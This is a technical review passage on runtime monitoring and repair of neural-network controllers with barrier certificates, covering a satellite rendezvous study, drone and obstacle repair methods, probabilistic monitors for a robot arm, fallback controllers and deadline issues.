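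However, the monitor skips the barrier check in this case, whereas the soundness theorem assumes a verifier that checks the conditions throughout the region. The algorithm as printed can therefore let the state leave D without an alarm. If an unsafe state later comes within reach, b is negative at both ends of the line in step 4, and the search may find no boundary between them. Raising an alarm whenever b is negative at a reading would fix this.

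If the region does contain an unsafe state, a positive verdict depends on the barrier check, but the paper doesn't make clear which inputs this check covers. Its conditions use the controller's actual input at each boundary state, but the monitor has no access to the controller. The monitor could test whether *every* allowed input keeps b from falling, but the vehicle would fail this test on every piece of the boundary because it can always drive straight out. It could instead test whether *some* allowed input keeps b from falling, as SEEV does. The experiments suggest the second test, since the monitor raised no alarms for two networks that had passed SEEV. In that case, a positive verdict shows that a safe input exists at each boundary state within reach, but the controller still needs a safety filter to ensure that it applies one.

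### The satellite study

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on the spacecraft rendezvous benchmark, with a control interval of 0.1 seconds. They ran SEEV on each of four networks and then monitored 323 trajectories from random starting states. "Warnings" below is the number of trajectories on which the monitor found a violation.

| Layers × neurons | SEEV, whole boundary | Warnings, 40 steps | Warnings, 120 steps | Warnings, 200 steps | Average time per check, 200 steps (ms) |
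|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 4 × 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 8 × 16 | no result in 2 h | 5 | 63 | 164 | 4.0 without a warning, 7.8 with |
| 16 × 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 68 | 181 | 4.4 without a warning, 8.9 with |

The advantage of monitoring is clearest on the third network, where SEEV reached no answer in two hours but the monitor found violations in checks that took a few milliseconds. An engineer could therefore also use the monitor before deployment to search for counterexamples along simulated trajectories. On the fourth network, SEEV found a fault in six seconds, so monitoring gained little.

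The two faulty networks had the same number of trajectories without a warning at each horizon: 318 at 40 steps, 255 at 120 and 142 at 200. This would make sense if the lookahead region never contained an unsafe state in those trajectories, since that does not depend on the network. In that case, the fourth network failed on every trajectory where the monitor checked the barrier. For the third network, the trajectories with and without a warning add up to only 318 at 120 steps and 306 at 200, and the paper does not explain the missing ones.

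The experiments measure how often the monitor finds a faulty certificate. They do not include a fail-safe manoeuvre, and the paper does not report how many satellites would have entered the unsafe set. The equations of motion were linear, which makes the lookahead region and the barrier check easier to compute.

### Repair without a new proof

Yu and colleagues use their monitors to improve a controller and its barrier. They run the system many times, collect the states that trigger alarms, and retrain both networks on those states. This method is similar to the training loops that use counterexamples, but it does not use a verifier.

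The main benchmark is a delivery drone with eight state variables that flies among 1,024 other drones. The "safety rate" is the share of time the drone spends outside the unsafe set, averaged over 50 runs. Training on 1,000 monitored runs gave these results:

| Data used for retraining | States added | Safety rate (%) | Time with b ≥ 0 (%) | Time with the inequality satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
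| None (before repair) | – | 93.99 | 87.03 | 45.38 |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61 | – | – |
| CertPM alarms | 548 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 90.66 |
| PredPM alarms, few warnings | 146 | 99.06 | 100.00 | 90.11 |
| PredPM alarms, many warnings | 1,000 | 99.09 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

Alarms based on the barrier gave a better controller than unsafe states alone, even though they added fewer states. This supports monitoring the certificate as well as collisions. The differences between CertPM and PredPM are too small to rank them, since the paper doesn't report the spread of its results.

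At a safety rate of 99.13%, the drone spends about one second of each 120-second run in the unsafe set, down from about seven. The barrier inequality failed more than 9% of the time after repair with CertPM, so the repaired barrier was still invalid. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee correctness and works best when the original controller already has a safety rate of at least 90%.

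The second benchmark was a ship with six state variables among 32 other ships. Its controller already had a safety rate close to 100%, so the controller was kept fixed and only the barrier was retrained, which reduced the number of violations.

### Repair with a new proof

The method of Lv and colleagues, which repairs the barrier only in a box around a new obstacle, does end in a proof. The old proof still applies to steps that stay outside the box. The program has to verify three conditions for the new barrier inside it:

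- it is at least zero at every state where the system can enter the box;
- it is negative at every state in the obstacle;
- elsewhere in the box, its value after one step is at least a fixed fraction of its value before.

The program checks infinitely many states by testing a grid of points and requiring the condition to hold at each one with a margin. If the condition's value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, a margin of 0.02 at every grid point ensures that the condition also holds between them.

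The program must also verify crossings into and out of the box. Let λ be the fraction required outside the box. On entry, the lowest value of the new barrier just after the crossing, multiplied by a chosen scaling factor, must be at least λ times the highest value of the old barrier just before it. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the old barrier's highest value before entry is 0.4, the scaled new barrier must be at least 0.2 at every entry state. A similar condition applies on exit. This test can reject a safe repair, because safety requires only that the barrier value after a crossing be nonnegative.

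The proof assumes known equations, a bounded state space, and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, controller and barrier. Lv and colleagues leave out sensor noise and model error, but suggest enlarging the obstacle or the margins when these errors have known bounds. For several obstacles, they also assume that the system cannot jump from one repair box to another in a single step. Obstacles that are too close together have to share a box.

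The repair times for the first and third obstacles show how much the method gains from reusing earlier repairs:

| Benchmark | Full retraining, first obstacle (s) | Local repair, first obstacle (s) | Local repair, third obstacle (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 86 |

Full retraining did not succeed within two hours for any later obstacle, so the reported 17.3-fold speed-up averages only three cases, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. The first pendulum repair took more than 15 minutes, most of it spent retraining both networks inside the box.

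Repair also depends on the size of the box. With the third obstacle, shrinking the default box to 60% made repair fail on all four benchmarks. Enlarging it to 140% forced local retraining on the mountain car (about 400 seconds) and the pendulum (about 860 seconds).

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with *shielding*, which checks and overrides inputs on every run. Over 200 runs of B1 with one new obstacle, shielding took 270 seconds, or about 1.35 seconds per run, while the repair took 68 seconds. At that rate, repair takes less total time than shielding after about 50 runs. For the pendulum, it does so after about 133 runs. However, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that shielding suits obstacles that soon disappear, because a shield can act on the first run.

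### When the alarm comes too late

Henzinger and colleagues concede that a fail-safe response may not prevent a violation if the system is already close to leaving D. They therefore suggest choosing a horizon at least as long as the response takes. But a longer horizon enlarges the lookahead region, which makes warnings more frequent. In the satellite study, extending the horizon from 4 to 20 seconds raised the number of warnings for the largest network from 5 to 181.

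The monitor in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) fits a polynomial to the latest states and extrapolates it, so it needs neither the system's equations nor the controller. The simplest version assumes constant velocity. If the acceleration is at most 1 and readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the predicted position can be wrong by up to 0.15 after half a second and 0.55 after one second. A guaranteed error bound therefore still requires a limit on the acceleration. More accurate polynomials require limits on higher derivatives, and these limits may not exist if a ReLU controller makes the acceleration change abruptly.

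Random disturbances make late alarms harder to avoid, because a single bad reading may be due to chance. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study barriers whose value must not fall on average. With the sign convention used here, such a barrier b is at most 1 everywhere and at most 0 at unsafe states. If b is valid, a system that starts at state x₀ stays safe with probability at least b(x₀).

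The simplest monitor for such a barrier raises an alarm when 1 − b reaches 20 times its starting value. A valid barrier triggers this alarm in at most 5% of runs. If b starts at 0.96, the alarm comes when b falls to 0.2. If b starts at 0.9, it would have to fall to −1, and the system may be in an unsafe state by then. Cao and colleagues therefore weight each change in b according to the recent trend. Their method keeps the same limit on false alarms, and in their tests it detected invalid barriers from many more starting states.

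In a test of the monitor, a large neural network controlled a robot arm by turning images and instructions into movements. The test added faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs (46.11%). Locking the joints at the first alarm reduced this to 19 runs (10.56%). In some of those 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm.

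This test used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 22.22% of runs were still unsafe. Stopping the arm also cut the share of completed tasks from 6.67% to 5.56%.

Cao and colleagues stress that their alarm is evidence against the barrier's validity and does not predict an unsafe state. Because the barrier's guarantee is probabilistic, a run can become unsafe without an alarm even when the barrier is valid.

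### A fallback has to exist

Locking a robot arm's joints is a simple fallback, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Although a valid barrier would supply a safe input at every state in D, an alarm means this barrier may be wrong, so the fallback needs its own justification.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to use a backup controller. One is to verify the controller and the switching rule beforehand. The other makes no assumptions about the backup controller and simulates it during operation, so the system can return at any time to the latest trajectory that passed the simulation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and proves it safe. In one case study, the architecture prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers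 occasionally issue unsafe commands.

In the example of the aircraft and the tree, suppose the fallback is a hard turn held indefinitely. An aircraft pointed straight at the trunk clears it only if the turn starts at least 0.66 away. Before each step of length 0.1, the program checks whether a hard turn would still be safe after the step. At a distance of 0.8 the check passes, because the step will leave the aircraft at 0.7. The next check fails, because another step would leave the aircraft at 0.6. The program therefore starts the turn at 0.7, which the previous check has already shown to be safe.

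These checks protect the aircraft indefinitely, although each covers only one step and one manoeuvre. They work only if the model is exact, the tree does not move, and the aircraft starts in a state where a safe turn exists. The aircraft also needs a rule for ending the turn. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, lists such a rule among the requirements for safe switching, because a system that returns control too readily may switch back and forth.

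### Missed deadlines

The soundness theorem of Henzinger and colleagues requires *every* check to finish within ε seconds. In the satellite study, checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, far below the 100-millisecond control interval, but the paper gives no maximum. The average includes many quick checks that end as soon as the program finds no unsafe state within reach. The most important checks, those near the boundary, take longer because more linear regions need verifying.

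Henzinger and colleagues propose running several checks in parallel. If each check takes c seconds, the monitor can start a new one every ε seconds, with a lookahead of c + ε + h seconds. For example, if each check takes 0.35 seconds and readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, the monitor needs four parallel processes and a lookahead of 0.45 + h seconds. This works only if the larger region covered by the longer lookahead does not increase the checking time too much.

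A simpler precaution is to treat a late result as an alarm. When a result is due, the last positive result still covers the next h seconds, the time reserved for the fallback. A slow computer then causes unnecessary interventions but does not break the guarantee.

### States that no run has visited

Henzinger and colleagues argue that verifying the whole state space is wasteful because a system visits only a tiny part of it. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional space has 10¹² points, while a single path passes through only about 100. This comparison understates the monitor's work, because the monitor has to cover every state the system could reach within the lookahead, not just those on the path. A lookahead region ten grid points wide in each of the six dimensions contains a million points.

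A long safe run is also weak evidence that the next one will be safe. With a 40-step horizon, the network with eight layers of 16 neurons completed 318 of 323 satellite trajectories without a warning. With a 200-step horizon, the same monitor found violations on 164. Henzinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that an incorrect certificate can be good enough in part of the state space. An engineer who relies on such a certificate has to keep the monitor running, because the next trajectory may start outside that part.
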